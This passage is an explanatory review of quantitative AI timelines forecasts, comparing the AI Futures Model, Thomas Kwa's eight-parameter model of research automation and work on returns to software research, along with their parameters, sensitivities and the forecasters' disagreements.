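In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* replaced the model behind *AI 2027*. It simulates AI research from today's coding assistants to superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks. It calculates how much AI speeds up research from a chain of smaller effects, instead of starting from a guess at the speed-up at the milestone. Readers can therefore see and change each coupling constant, but there are more of them to estimate. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, a note on his own eight-parameter model, Thomas Kwa counts 33 parameters in the AI Futures Model. The AI Futures Project took some of their values from data and calls the rest "intuitive guesses".

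With Lifland's median parameters and superexponential growth, the older model predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027, while the new one predicts it in December 2031. The forecasters attribute about two of these five years to AI helping less before the milestone. They attribute about one year each to revised parameter estimates, slower projected growth in computing power and staff, and limited computing power for experiments. They say better equations changed their views more than new evidence did.

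### From coding to research

The first stage ends with the Automated Coder. In the model, the share of coding tasks that AI can do rises with effective compute along a logistic curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. The curve levels off at 105%, because with a ceiling of 100% a few tasks would always need people and the Automated Coder would never arrive. Kwa finds the 105% figure somewhat arbitrary.

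As in Davidson's takeoff model, tasks that still need people limit the gains from automating the others. The model sets the constant for this effect, ρ, to −2. With unlimited AI labour on the automated tasks, automating half of all coding tasks would be equivalent to having 2.8 times as many engineers, and automating 90% would be equivalent to having 32 times as many. By default, coding speed rises roughly with the square root of the number of engineers. The project's median estimate was that the AI of late 2025 was equivalent to having 1.8 times as many engineers, which makes coding about 1.34 times as fast. With Lifland's parameters, research as a whole was then only 1.1 times as fast, since experiments also need computing power.

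The maximum size of this effect depends on how fast research would be if coding took no time. The forecasters' 90% interval for this constant runs from 2 to 201 times the present speed. The table shows the results of their equation at both ends of the interval and at a value in the middle, with computing power, research taste and the other constants held fixed.

| Research speed if coding took no time | With coding 1.34x as fast | With coding 10x as fast |
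|---|---|---|
| 2x | 1.03x | 1.2x |
| 20x | 1.11x | 2.1x |
| 201x | 1.18x | 3.3x |

The present speed-ups are too similar for any existing measurement of uplift to distinguish the rows. The forecasters had to rely on thought experiments about what human researchers would achieve with, for example, unlimited coding labour or ten times the computing power. Kwa pointed out that a superhuman researcher might also learn to run experiments with less computing power, which these estimates leave out.

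### Research taste and the feedback loop

Once AI has automated coding, further increases in coding speed help less and less, because the company runs out of computing power for experiments. Further progress depends on research taste, the skill of choosing good experiments and learning from them. The model measures taste on a human scale, where a researcher at the 99.9th percentile gets 3.7 times as much value from each experiment as the median researcher. As effective compute grows, AI moves up this scale and replaces the researchers it has overtaken. The second stage ends with the Superhuman AI Researcher, whose taste matches the best researcher's at the company.

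The coupling constant in this stage is the rate at which AI's taste improves with effective compute. The forecasters estimated it from how quickly AI has moved through the human range on other measures. In August 2026, Lifland raised his estimate by about a tenth after seeing P-Zero Research's unpublished tests of AI research taste. Kokotajlo's estimate was already about 30% above Lifland's new one. The scale is also uncertain beyond the human range. Extending it to nine standard deviations above the median gives an AI whose research ideas are about 50 times as good, and Kwa said he had no idea whether that is realistic.

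In the third stage, AI does all the research and improves itself. Research effort is taste multiplied by the rate of experiments, and software efficiency S grows according to

dS/dt = S^(1−β) × research effort

where β measures how much harder further gains become as software improves. Suppose that computing power and coding speed stay fixed and that taste rises in proportion to S^m. The growth rate of S is then proportional to S^(m−β). This is the growth law of the 1960 population model, with ε equal to m − β.

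In the median case of December 2025, m was 0.248 and β was 0.315. That makes ε slightly negative, so each doubling of research speed takes 20% longer than the one before. If m were more than 27% higher, growth would accelerate instead. This happens in 38% of the simulations, and the forecasters call it a taste-only singularity. The other simulations can still reach superintelligence quickly, because computing power keeps growing. A modest error in either m or β is enough to change the sign of ε.

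The simulation also leaves out AI's effect on chip design, chip production and the wider economy. Lifland therefore put the probability that superintelligence follows within three years of the Automated Coder at 60%, up from the model's 43%.

### Which parameters matter most

In the project's sensitivity analysis, a few parameters had most of the influence on the results, and AI Futures Project staff put the five most important on the model's front page. The date of the Automated Coder is very sensitive to three numbers about METR's time horizon: its present doubling time, the horizon that the Automated Coder requires, and how the difficulty of each doubling changes. The time from there to superintelligence is most sensitive to how fast AI's research taste improves. Several other constants can lengthen this period beyond six and a half years, including the effect of unlimited coding labour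 and the 3.7x difference between a top researcher and a median one.

The effect of coding on research therefore matters less for the first milestone than its wide range suggests, probably because AI gives research little help until most of the wait is over.

### The doubling-difficulty growth factor

The doubling-difficulty growth factor has the largest effect of any parameter on the Automated Coder date. It specifies how much harder or easier each doubling of the time horizon is than the last. At a factor of 1, every doubling requires the same number of orders of magnitude of effective compute. At 0.9, each doubling requires 10% fewer than the one before, and the horizon becomes infinite at a finite level of effective compute. Above 1, each doubling requires more than the one before.

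The *AI 2027* rule had a similar constant, but it shortened doublings in calendar time. In the AI Futures Model, the constant relates the horizon to effective compute, so the model can account separately for AI's help with research and for slower growth in computing power.

The next table leaves out both effects. It assumes that effective compute grows at a constant pace, the 80% horizon starts at one hour, and the first doubling takes four months. Horizons are in working time.

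| Growth factor | 1 month | 1 year | 3 years | 125 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 22 months | 27 months | 29 months | 34 months |
| 0.95 | 25 months | 34 months | 38 months | 48 months |
| 1 | 29 months | 44 months | 50 months | 72 months |
| 1.05 | 34 months | 57 months | 68 months | 112 months |

In the full model, the differences are larger because growth in computing power and staff slows in later years, which lengthens the long waits most. Kwa found that changing the factor alone could move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The 2049 date is for a factor of exactly 1, probably with Lifland's other parameters. With Kokotajlo's parameters, a factor of 1 gives 2034, five years later than with the superexponential growth he prefers. If he also uses the doubling time of about four months seen in recent data, the date is 2030. A factor above 1 can delay the date by any amount.

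The factor's value can't be determined from existing time horizons, partly because the model uses effective compute, which nobody measures directly. The forecasters simulate how research would have gone without AI's help and use the result to convert release dates into effective compute. If horizons grow faster after some date, the factor may be below 1, or effective compute may have grown faster than the forecasters thought. A chart of horizons looks the same in both cases.

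Kokotajlo prefers a superexponential curve on theoretical grounds, but he leans against treating the faster growth since 2024 as evidence for it. Progress also sped up on other benchmarks, where he has no reason to expect superexponential growth. He thinks a more likely cause is that companies greatly expanded reinforcement learning from a small base, which they can't keep doing at the same pace.

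The choice of tasks can also change the curve's shape. When METR changed its task suite in January 2026, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell by about as much as a factor of 0.9 would shorten it over two doublings. Horizons differ greatly between kinds of work, and some kinds may not have one. METR notes that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. On SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance software jobs, OpenAI found that a job's price didn't predict whether a model would succeed. Price should roughly follow the hours an engineer needs, so it is unclear what a horizon on those jobs would measure. Kwa concludes that time horizon is too poorly defined to determine the factor.

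### The dispute about infinite horizons

Without data to settle the question, the forecasters again rely mainly on the argument that an AI better than people at every task must have an infinite horizon. A physicist disagreed in a comment on the AI Futures Project blog. He argued that a programmer's career contains perhaps ten years of actual programming, so an AI with a ten-year horizon would already be superhuman. He added that chess engines play far better than any person but don't solve infinitely long puzzles. In his view, the horizon of any finite system can keep growing exponentially without becoming infinite.

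Kokotajlo answered with a toy model in which people and AI both achieve more as they spend longer on a task. Today's AI starts ahead, but people gain more from extra time and eventually overtake it. The horizon is the point at which they overtake it. Once AI gains at least as much from extra time, people never catch up and the horizon is infinite. The physicist replied that returns to extra time diminish and eventually stop. Kokotajlo agreed but said that the toy model gives the same qualitative result even when the curves flatten.

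The toy model shows how a horizon could become infinite but does little to establish when, since that depends on when the acceleration starts. Kokotajlo accepted that an exponential trend with a lower horizon requirement is also a reasonable view. The two views can agree closely, so the factor and the horizon requirement have to be judged together. In the table, a factor of 0.9 with a three-year requirement gives a wait of 29 months, and so does a factor of 1 with a one-month requirement.

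Another reader asked why the argument should affect the date. If horizons become infinite because of how METR defines them, we learn about the relation between ability and horizon, but not about how soon AI will become more able. The forecasters replied that a very long horizon is direct evidence that an AI can automate coding. That is a fair answer only if we know how long the horizon must be.

### One year or 125 years

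In December 2025, Lifland's median estimate of the 80% horizon required for the Automated Coder was 125 years, while Kokotajlo's was 3 years. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, Kokotajlo cut his estimate to 1 year because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That model's measured 80% horizon was a little over an hour at the time, so he was using a single model to judge what an AI with a horizon about 2,000 times longer could do.

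Changing the required horizon after seeing a useful model is reasonable in principle. If an AI with a one-hour horizon already does much of an engineer's work, a very long horizon may be unnecessary. But if the forecaster can change the required horizon whenever a model seems better or worse than its measured horizon, the horizon trend can't test the forecast.

One reader argued for a lower requirement because METR mostly tested models with basic tools, while companies can build software that splits a large project into parts and checks each one. The forecasters replied that METR had since compared its setup with products such as Claude Code, but agreed that lowering the requirement a little would be reasonable.

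In April, Kokotajlo also shortened his estimate of the present doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, which mattered more than his cut in the requirement from 3 years to 1. Lifland shortened his estimate to 4.5 months. In the simplified calculation with a growth factor of 0.9, Kokotajlo's new doubling time brings the date forward by 11 months, and the lower requirement brings it forward by 2. With a factor of 1, the new doubling time brings it forward by 19 months and the lower requirement by 6. Raising the requirement from Kokotajlo's 1 year to Lifland's 125 years delays the date by 7 months with a factor of 0.9 and by 28 months with a factor of 1.

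### Two more anchors

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project added two other ways of setting the Automated Coder's effective compute, to depend less on these judgements. One uses coding uplift, as in the three-parameter uplift model, and the other uses the revenue of the leading AI company. The forecasters give the most weight to uplift because they find it easier to judge how much uplift corresponds to the milestone, and growth in uplift looks closer to exponential.

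Kwa had argued in February for using uplift instead of horizons. He took an uplift of 1.6x at the start of 2026, which in his simplified model implies that AI had automated 37.5% of the work, and assumed at most 20% a year earlier. If automation continued along the same logistic curve, it would reach 95% of AI research at a horizon of about 14 years. That is far below Lifland's 125 years, and Kwa thought it made dates as late as 2049 unlikely. Lifland doubted that uplift would narrow the range much, since there was so little evidence about its present value or trend.

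A later correction supports Lifland's doubts. The 1.6x uplift came from the project's website and should have been 1.8x. Repeating Kwa's calculation with 1.8x lowers the horizon from 14 years to about 1 year, so a small change in the estimate of today's uplift had a larger effect than most of the disagreements about the horizon.

The uplift anchor also depends on the ceiling of the automation curve. The logistic curve reaches full automation 3.0 units above its midpoint if the ceiling is 105%, and 4.6 units above it if the ceiling is 101%. Kwa's figures imply that automation advances by roughly one unit a year, so the choice of ceiling could change the date of full automation by about a year and a half. Data from a period of partial automation cannot show where the curve levels off.

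For the revenue anchor, the forecasters fitted revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index. So far revenue has risen tenfold for every 15 points, which is about a year of progress at the current pace. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $1 billion to $9 billion in 2025 and more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026. The forecasters expect revenue growth to slow soon and use a rate of five to seven times a year.

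Forecasting from revenue still requires guessing how much revenue a company would have when it builds the Automated Coder. If revenue grows sixfold a year, a tenfold difference in that guess moves the forecast date by about 15 months. Revenue also depends on prices, profit margins and how much computing power a company uses to serve customers, and none of these directly measures whether AI can replace engineers.

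### The forecasts from December to August

The published medians combine the model's output with each forecaster's own adjustments.

| Forecaster | December 2025 | April 2026 | August 2026 | 90% likely by (August) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | late 2029 | mid-2028 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | no forecast | no forecast | January 2029 | later than January 2035 |
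| Eli Lifland | 2032 | mid-2030 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

In December, Lifland's parameters gave a median of late 2030. He moved it to mid-2032 because the model might contain unknown mistakes and because a shortage of training data could slow progress. He also moved the 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. Kokotajlo felt the Automated Coder was less than five years away, but mostly trusted the model over his intuition. He kept its median and widened the range in both directions.

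The April changes came partly from METR's new task suite and partly from newly released models, which had stayed on the fast trend. In December, Kokotajlo had thought it more likely than not that benchmark trends would slow within a year or two.

In August, Halstead found the model too confident and lowered its probability of the Automated Coder from 70% to 60% by January 2030, and from almost 90% to 80% by January 2035. One of his reasons was that AI's judgement and alignment might improve more slowly than its technical ability and become the bottleneck. Kokotajlo instead became slightly more confident because the anchors agreed, and moved his date one month earlier because events were following *AI 2027* at about 75% of its pace.

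The August medians apply only if nothing, such as government intervention, slows development below the technically feasible pace. It had been unclear whether the earlier forecasts had the same condition. The project's supplementary materials implied that they allowed for slowdowns, but some of the forecasters had assumed there would be none. The condition may therefore explain part of the shift from April, but only for forecasters who had previously allowed for slowdowns.

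Kokotajlo and Lifland have access to the same model and evidence, but their medians were a little over two years apart in August, about the same as in April. When a reader pointed out a similar lack of convergence on a later milestone, Lifland called it somewhat concerning.

### How independent the anchors are

Kokotajlo wrote that he was struck that all three anchors had independently led him to basically the same answer. He had guessed the parameters before anyone calculated the dates, so he had not simply adjusted them until they matched. The agreement is some evidence for the answer, because the thresholds are in different units (working years, multiples of human speed and dollars) and a large mistake about the doubling-difficulty growth factor would affect the horizon anchor much more than the other two.

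But he chose all three thresholds himself, after years of thinking about when AI would automate coding. The forecasters acknowledge that they may have subconsciously chosen values that confirmed their existing views. They tried not to look at results before choosing, although Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift model before he set his uplift parameters. Lifland and Kokotajlo had the same three anchors available, but Lifland's overall median is more than two years later, so the forecaster seems to affect the date more than the anchor does.

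The three calculations also share most of the model. Each anchor sets only the effective compute that the Automated Coder requires. The same projections of computing power, staff and software progress then determine when developers reach it. If computing power grows more slowly than projected, all three dates will be too early. Much of the evidence comes from one company, since Anthropic's models were among the leaders on METR's chart, its staff supplied the uplift surveys and its revenue growth informed the revenue anchor.

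Suppose each anchor's date has a typical error of 24 months. If the errors are independent, the average of the three dates has a typical error of 14 months. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, that rises to 22 months, hardly better than using one anchor. Nobody has estimated the correlation, but the anchors share so much structure that a high value is more plausible than zero.

Kwa's simplified model provides a more independent check on the AI Futures Model. It leaves out time horizons, research taste and full automation, but its median date for automating 99% of AI research is still 2032, close to the project's forecasts at the time. METR published his conclusion that the larger model's results are "fairly robust to simplifications". However, Kwa took many of his parameter values from other timelines models and from asking around, so his model is not fully independent of the judgements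 behind the larger one.

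## An eight-parameter model of research automation

Thomas Kwa found the AI Futures Model very complex and too sensitive to assumptions about time horizons, so he wrote a smaller model in about 15 hours. METR published it as a research note in February 2026. The smaller model has 8 parameters instead of 33 and predicts when AI will be able to do 99% of AI research and development. It leaves out time horizons and therefore the doubling-difficulty growth factor. It also doesn't model research taste separately, so Kwa uses it to date milestones up to the Superhuman AI Researcher, not to describe what happens afterwards.

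### The two equations

One equation gives the pace of software progress:

S′ = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

S is software efficiency, or how much a developer gets out of a given amount of computing power, and S′ is how fast S rises. L is the number of human researchers, C is computing power, and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do.

The division by 1 − f represents the effect of automation. Kwa assumes that people work only on the tasks AI can't do, so when AI takes over half the tasks, the same staff can put twice as much labour into each of the others. He also assumes that AI does its tasks too fast to hold anything up, and that extra work on one task can't make up for too little on another. Automation then has exactly the same effect as multiplying the number of researchers by 1/(1 − f), which is 2 at 50% automation, 10 at 90% and 100 at 99%. The AI Futures Model lets tasks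 substitute for each other slightly, so the same amount of automation can be equivalent to a larger increase in researchers.

The exponents α and ζ measure how strongly the pace of research depends on labour and computing power. Both are below 1, so doubling labour or computing power alone less than doubles the pace. The constant β measures how much harder software is to improve as it gets better. Software keeps improving by the same percentage each year only if research output grows in proportion to S^β.

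The other equation gives the automated share:

f = 1 / (1 + (H / (C × S))^v)

Here C × S is the effective compute of the best AI, and H is the level of effective compute at which AI can do half of all research tasks. The exponent v, the automation velocity, measures how quickly automation rises with effective compute. Kwa states its inverse, 1/v. Effective compute has to grow by a factor of e^(1/v) to raise the automated share of research tasks from 50% to 73%.

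The equation is easier to use when rearranged:

f / (1 − f) = (C × S / H)^v

The left side is the number of automated tasks per human task. It equals 1/(1 − f) − 1, the gain in labour from using AI. If effective compute grows at a steady pace, this gain doubles at regular intervals, as the gain from coding uplift does in the three-parameter uplift model.

### The parameter values

| Input | Value or range |
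|---|---|
| Growth of software efficiency in January 2026 | 5x a year |
| Automated share f in January 2026 | 25% to 50% |
| 1/v | 1.5 to 4.2 |
| β | 0.3 to 1 |
| α + ζ | 0.8 to 1 |
| Labour share, α / (α + ζ) | 0.12 to 0.35 |
| Human researchers | double every year until 2029, then grow 10% a year |
| Computing power | 2.6x a year until 2029, then slowing from 2x in 2030 to 1.25x in 2058 |

Kwa calls these assumptions "basically educated guesses from other AI timelines models and asking around". His projection for computing power is consistent with Epoch AI's near-term estimates and follows the AI Futures Model's projection after 2030. His METR colleague David Rein would have set the lower end of 1/v at 2.1 instead of 1.5.

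Each simulation picks the uncertain values independently from triangular distributions, which make values near the ends of a range rare.

### How automation velocity sets the date

The effect of v is simple to calculate by hand. As automation rises from 40% to 99%, f/(1 − f) grows from 0.67 to 99, a factor of about 148, or e^5. Effective compute therefore has to grow by a factor of e^(5/v). At the starting pace, software improves 5x a year and computing power grows 2.6x, so effective compute grows 13x a year. The table assumes that this pace never changes.

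| 1/v | Growth needed from 40% to 99% | Wait | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1,800x | 2.9 years | late 2028 |
| 2.1 | 36,000x | 4.1 years | early 2030 |
| 2.85 | 1.5 million x | 5.6 years | mid-2031 |
| 3.6 | 66 million x | 7.0 years | early 2033 |
| 4.2 | 1.3 billion x | 8.2 years | early 2034 |

One end of Kwa's range requires more than 700,000 times as much effective compute as the other, but effective compute grows so fast that the two dates are only about five years apart.

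The wait also depends on where automation starts and where the forecaster sets the milestone. With 1/v in the middle of its range, starting at 25% instead of 50% adds 1.2 years. Setting the milestone at 90% makes the date 2.7 years earlier, and setting it at 99.9% makes it 2.6 years later.

### What the simulations give

In the full simulation, the median date for 99% automation is 2032 (the note gives late 2032 in its summary and mid-2032 further down). This is somewhat later than the date in the table's middle row, mainly because growth in computing power slows after 2029. By 2035, research output is typically 300 to 3,000 times its starting level.

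Kwa varied each parameter while sampling the others from their ranges. Higher β and higher 1/v delayed the milestone most, and the other parameters had modest effects.

In the first year, software improves fivefold. Keeping up that pace requires research output to grow by a factor of 5^β, which is 1.6 if β is 0.3, 2.8 if β is 0.65 and 5 if β is 1. With the other constants in the middle of their ranges, more staff, computing power and automation together raise research output about 2.5x, so software progress speeds up at the low end of the range for β and slows down at the high end. But a β of 0.9 moves Kwa's median only to 2034, because computing power keeps growing even if software progress slows.

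The labour share determines how strongly AI's help drives research, but it matters much less than one might expect. Kwa explains that labour and computing power both grow quickly, so it makes little difference which counts for more. In the first year of the mid-range case, research labour grows about 3.2x through hiring and automation, while computing power grows 2.6x. Research output then grows 2.4x with a labour share of 0.12 and 2.5x with a share of 0.35. If computing power stopped growing, the same increase in the labour share would nearly triple the growth rate of research output.

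Most of the growth in research output in this model comes from computing power. With mid-range values of α (0.21) and ζ (0.69), a thousandfold increase in computing power by 2035 multiplies research output by about 120. Raising automation from 40% to between 99% and 99.9% multiplies output by only 2.4 to 3.8, and hiring multiplies it by a little under 2. Kwa's model would therefore predict a similar date even if the feedback from AI to research were much weaker, so its prediction is little evidence of how strong that feedback is.

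### The case for a date before 2036

Kwa finds that the AI Futures Model's results are robust to simplification. He also suspects that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless someone deliberately slows AI down or progress stalls. A stall here means that growth in computing power and staff slows around 2030, nobody finds a better architecture, and companies run out of new things to spend resources on.

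He argues that a longer delay requires both 1/v and β to be high. The median stays before 2036 unless 1/v is above 3.6, and high β alone moves it only to 2034. He also assumes that AI never automates everything, that its capabilities never grow superexponentially, and that tasks can't substitute for each other, all of which should push the date back.

This is a good argument against anyone who accepts the model's structure and disputes one number, but it is weaker as a statement of probability. If the triangular distributions peak in the middle of their ranges, 1/v exceeds 3.6 in about 10% of simulations and β exceeds 0.9 in about 4%. Because Kwa draws them independently, both happen in only about one simulation in 250. With flat distributions over the same ranges, it would be about one in 30, and nobody has evidence for either shape. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project commented that the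 model seemed to give an implausibly high probability of 99% automation before 2040. Kwa replied that he was more uncertain overall than the model's output suggested.

Another reader objected to treating a narrower range of dates as an improvement, arguing that precise models tend to make people overconfident. Kwa answered that forecasters shouldn't artificially widen a model's ranges to match their overall uncertainty. If the two differ, the model probably leaves something out, and the modeller has to decide whether adding it is worth the effort.

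### The shape of the automation curve

Every simulation uses the same two functional forms, so varying the parameters can't show what happens if either form is wrong.

The equation for research output combines labour and computing power in Cobb-Douglas form, in which enough of one can always make up for a shortage of the other. This is the one simplification that Kwa says makes his dates earlier than the AI Futures Model's. Lifland had avoided it because it implies infinite progress from infinite computing power. Kwa didn't find that so implausible, and added that the ratio of labour to computing power changes only 10- to 100-fold over the period, too little to affect the results much. A commenter tested this by substituting a form in which a shortage of either can hold research back. The date moved by perhaps two years, though the commenter had expected a large effect, as most economists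 would.

The same commenter then switched off software progress completely. This delayed 99% automation by about 13 years, but the model still reached it by 2045. The logistic curve and the projected growth in computing power are therefore enough to produce a date on their own. The commenter concluded that the equation for software progress hardly matters, which is an overstatement given the 13-year delay.

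Kwa chose a logistic curve because it is the simplest function that turns any number into a share between 0 and 1. It also matches his intuition that once AI does more than half of research, each further step in capability automates a constant fraction of what is left. Another commenter found this reasonable because the human share then falls roughly as a power of effective compute. The commenter saw this as consistent with Ord's constant failure rate, which fits time-horizon data decently.

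The curve could still have a different shape near the top. The table shows the time from 40% to 99% for four curves, with 1/v at 2.85 and effective compute growing 13x a year.

| Curve | Wait |
|---|---|
| levels off at 105%, as in the AI Futures Model | 3.7 years |
| levels off at 100%, as in Kwa's model | 5.6 years |
| as in Kwa's model up to 90%, then half the velocity | 8.2 years |
| levels off at 98% | never |

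No data from 2026 could distinguish these curves, because the ones that level off at 105% and 100% reach 60% automation about two weeks apart, and the third is identical to Kwa's until 90%.

The commenter contrasted Kwa's result with work by economists who expect hard-to-automate tasks to restrain growth. *Past Automation and Future AI* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) models the economy as a set of tasks in which weak links limit total output. Kwa's model assumes that tasks can't substitute for each other at all, which is at least as strict, so this assumption can't explain his early date. Kwa thought the real disagreement was whether AI research is much easier to automate than the rest of the economy. He agreed that the shape of the curve is very important and asked for ideas on how to measure it.

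### Whether a backtest is possible

Kwa would have liked to test the model on data from before 2026, but thinks this is probably not feasible because AI automated very little research before 2025. Still, if effective compute also grew 13x a year in the past, and AI could do 40% of research tasks in January 2026, the equation gives these shares for earlier years.

| 1/v | January 2023 | January 2025 |
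|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.4% | 11% |
| 2.85 | 4% | 21% |
| 4.2 | 10% | 27% |

The bottom row looks too high. It implies that AI could do a tenth of AI research within weeks of ChatGPT's release, and that by early 2025 using AI was equivalent to having 1.36 times as many researchers. METR's trial from that time found that AI slowed experienced developers down. Those developers didn't work at AI companies, so the trial is evidence against the slow end of Kwa's range but can't rule it out.

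Kwa's argument from uplift against very late dates is a similar check, but it depends on the share of research tasks AI could do in January 2026. If that share was only 25%, a 1/v of 4.2 implies 15% a year earlier, which is harder to dismiss.

### Measuring f and v

To estimate f, Kwa suggests running randomised trials, asking employees of AI companies, or analysing transcripts of people working with coding agents. METR (2026) made a first attempt at the transcript method a week after his note. It took 5,305 transcripts from seven of its technical staff and had a language model estimate how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. Comparing these estimates with the time people actually spent gave time savings of about 1.5x to 13x. The transcripts cover only work for which people chose to use AI, so these savings don't apply to all research. If they did, f would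 be anywhere from 33% to 92%, a difference equivalent to about three and a half years of progress in the mid-range case.

In July, Kwa estimated that AI had raised the output of Anthropic's researchers about 2.5x, which corresponds to an f of at least 60%. Nate Rush, a colleague at METR, thought Kwa had read too much into a single metric. Rush argued that if AI code is 1.5 times as long and about half of it has very little value, Anthropic's eightfold increase in code is closer to a 2.5-fold increase in real code. By Kwa's method, that makes researchers about 1.6 times as productive and lowers the corresponding f to 37%, the middle of the range Kwa had guessed for January. The same data are therefore consistent with f rising rapidly during 2026 or barely changing.

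Kwa proposes estimating v by repeating uplift studies over time, comparing older models with newer ones, counting the tasks AI takes over each year, or combining time horizons with a guess at how long research tasks are. Some of these methods can be tried with figures from several later sources. The next table converts those figures into Kwa's terms, assuming that effective compute grows 13x a year.

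| Evidence | 1/v | Wait from 40% to 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Kwa's range | 1.5 to 4.2 | 2.9 to 8.2 years |
| gain from coding uplift doubles every 5 months | 1.5 | 3.0 years |
| the same gain doubles every 3.5 months | 1.1 | 2.1 years |
| task lengths and time horizons | 1.0 (0.7 to 2.6) | 2.0 years (1.4 to 5.0) |
| Anthropic's share of autonomous work | 0.3 | 7 months |

The two doubling times come from the AI Futures Project, which uses them to set the steepness of its own automation curve. They describe the speed of coding, which AI automates sooner than the rest of research, so the true 1/v for all research is probably higher.

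The estimate from task lengths uses figures from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli 2026), which assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none that are longer. Long tasks are rare enough in METR's suite that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining work. Combined with the growth in horizons since 2023, this shrinks the human share much faster than Kwa's median does. But METR chose those tasks to measure time horizons, and their mix of lengths may not match the mix in AI research. If real research contains a larger share of long projects, automation will take longer.

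Anthropic reported the steepest rise, with AI doing 26% of research and development work in August 2026 with people supervising only at a high level, up from 1% in March (cited in Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*). This share can't be the same quantity as Kwa's f, which he had already put at 25% or more in January. The rise probably overstates v, because people can supervise AI less as they come to trust it, even if it can do hardly any new tasks.

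Anthropic has also made the kind of list Kwa had in mind. According to Tadepalli, the company sorted its model research and development into 378 categories, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI had automated each one. It published only the totals, so outsiders can't check whether the last few per cent of tasks are much harder to automate than the rest. METR had more access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

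## Returns to software research and the date of an intelligence explosion

Kwa's model stops when AI can do 99% of AI research. Chan and colleagues ask what happens if AI goes on to do all of it. They define an intelligence explosion as an acceleration in which advances that would have taken years happen within months. They focus on one driven by better software alone, because a company can put an improved AI to work on research almost immediately, while new chips take years to manufacture. Whether software progress then accelerates or fades depends on the returns to software research, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of a company's research effort.

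### The idea production function

The model comes from economists who study how research produces growth:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is software quality and E is research labour, human or AI. The exponent λ measures the returns to labour, so doubling E multiplies the pace of progress by 2^λ. As in Kwa's model, β represents the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Dividing both sides by A gives a growth rate of A^(−β) × E^λ, so each doubling of A divides the growth rate by 2^β if E stays the same.

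With human researchers, E grows only as fast as companies can hire. Under full automation, E grows with A. If A measures how cheaply an AI runs, doubling it lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. If A measures how cheaply a developer can train an AI, doubling it produces a better AI instead of more copies. Chan and colleagues then assume that research labour still rises in proportion, and they call this assumption potentially questionable. In both cases E is a constant times A, so the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β). This is the growth law of the 1960 population model, with

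ε = λ − β = β(r − 1), where r = λ/β

Growth accelerates if r is above 1, stays steady at exactly 1, and slows down below 1.

Chan and colleagues use a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, which makes r about 1.39. Each doubling of A doubles the AI workforce, which speeds progress by a factor of 2.64, while harder ideas slow it by a factor of 2.01. The growth rate rises by 31%, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as today after nine doublings, or about 17 months.

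### How the wait depends on r

As in the population model, A becomes infinite after a time of 1/(εg), where g is the initial growth rate. A doubling time of 4.5 months makes g about 15.4% a month. In the table, only r varies, with g fixed at this rate and β at 1.01.

| r | Wait until A is infinite | Wait until A has grown a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.727 | never | 135 months |
| 1 | never | 45 months |
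| 1.05 | 129 months | 38 months |
| 1.2 | 32 months | 24 months |
| 1.386 | 17 months | 16 months |
| 2.094 | 6 months | 6 months |

Raising r from 1.05 to 1.2 brings forward the date of infinite progress by eight years, while raising it from 1.386 to 2.094 brings it forward by 11 months. The thousandfold gain is a more sensible milestone because Chan and colleagues treat infinite progress as a sign that the model has broken down, and because r must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches physical limits. The wait for that gain changes smoothly as r passes 1, but it still differs by more than ten years between the first and last rows, where r is 0.727 and 2.094, the two ends of a published 90% interval.

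These waits start at full automation, so a forecaster has to add them to the date from a model such as Kwa's to get a calendar date.

The wait also depends on β, even when r is fixed. With r still at 1.386, a β of 0.5 doubles the wait for infinite A to 34 months. This matters because the data give some indication of the ratio λ/β but very little about λ or β alone. A λ of 1.40 is implausible, because it means doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress. With a λ of 1 and the same r, the wait is 23 months.

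### Where the estimates of r come from

Chan and colleagues took their λ and β from Ho and Whitfill, who published *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* with Epoch AI in November 2025. The values are averages over computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. For each field, Ho and Whitfill counted the papers published each year as a proxy for research effort and compared the growth in that count with an estimate of how fast software had improved.

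The central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9, with the highest for language models. In the table's terms, these two values correspond to waits of 32 and 7 months respectively. Only the 90% interval for language models, 1.07 to 3.21, lies entirely above 1. The intervals for the other two fields are 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71.

Three fields is a small sample, and the data on each are limited. Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of software progress for each field, not yearly measurements, so they had to assume steady progress. They could not fit the equation in the usual way and instead used Bayesian inference, which starts from a prior guess about the parameters. Their counts of papers also miss ideas from other fields. For example, language models use residual connections, which owe much to computer vision. Ho and Whitfill think counting effort more broadly might raise r, since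 academic research has probably grown more slowly than research at AI companies.

They also tried a second method that doesn't need papers. If progress is steady, r equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs:

r = g_A / (s × g_K + (1 − s) × g_L)

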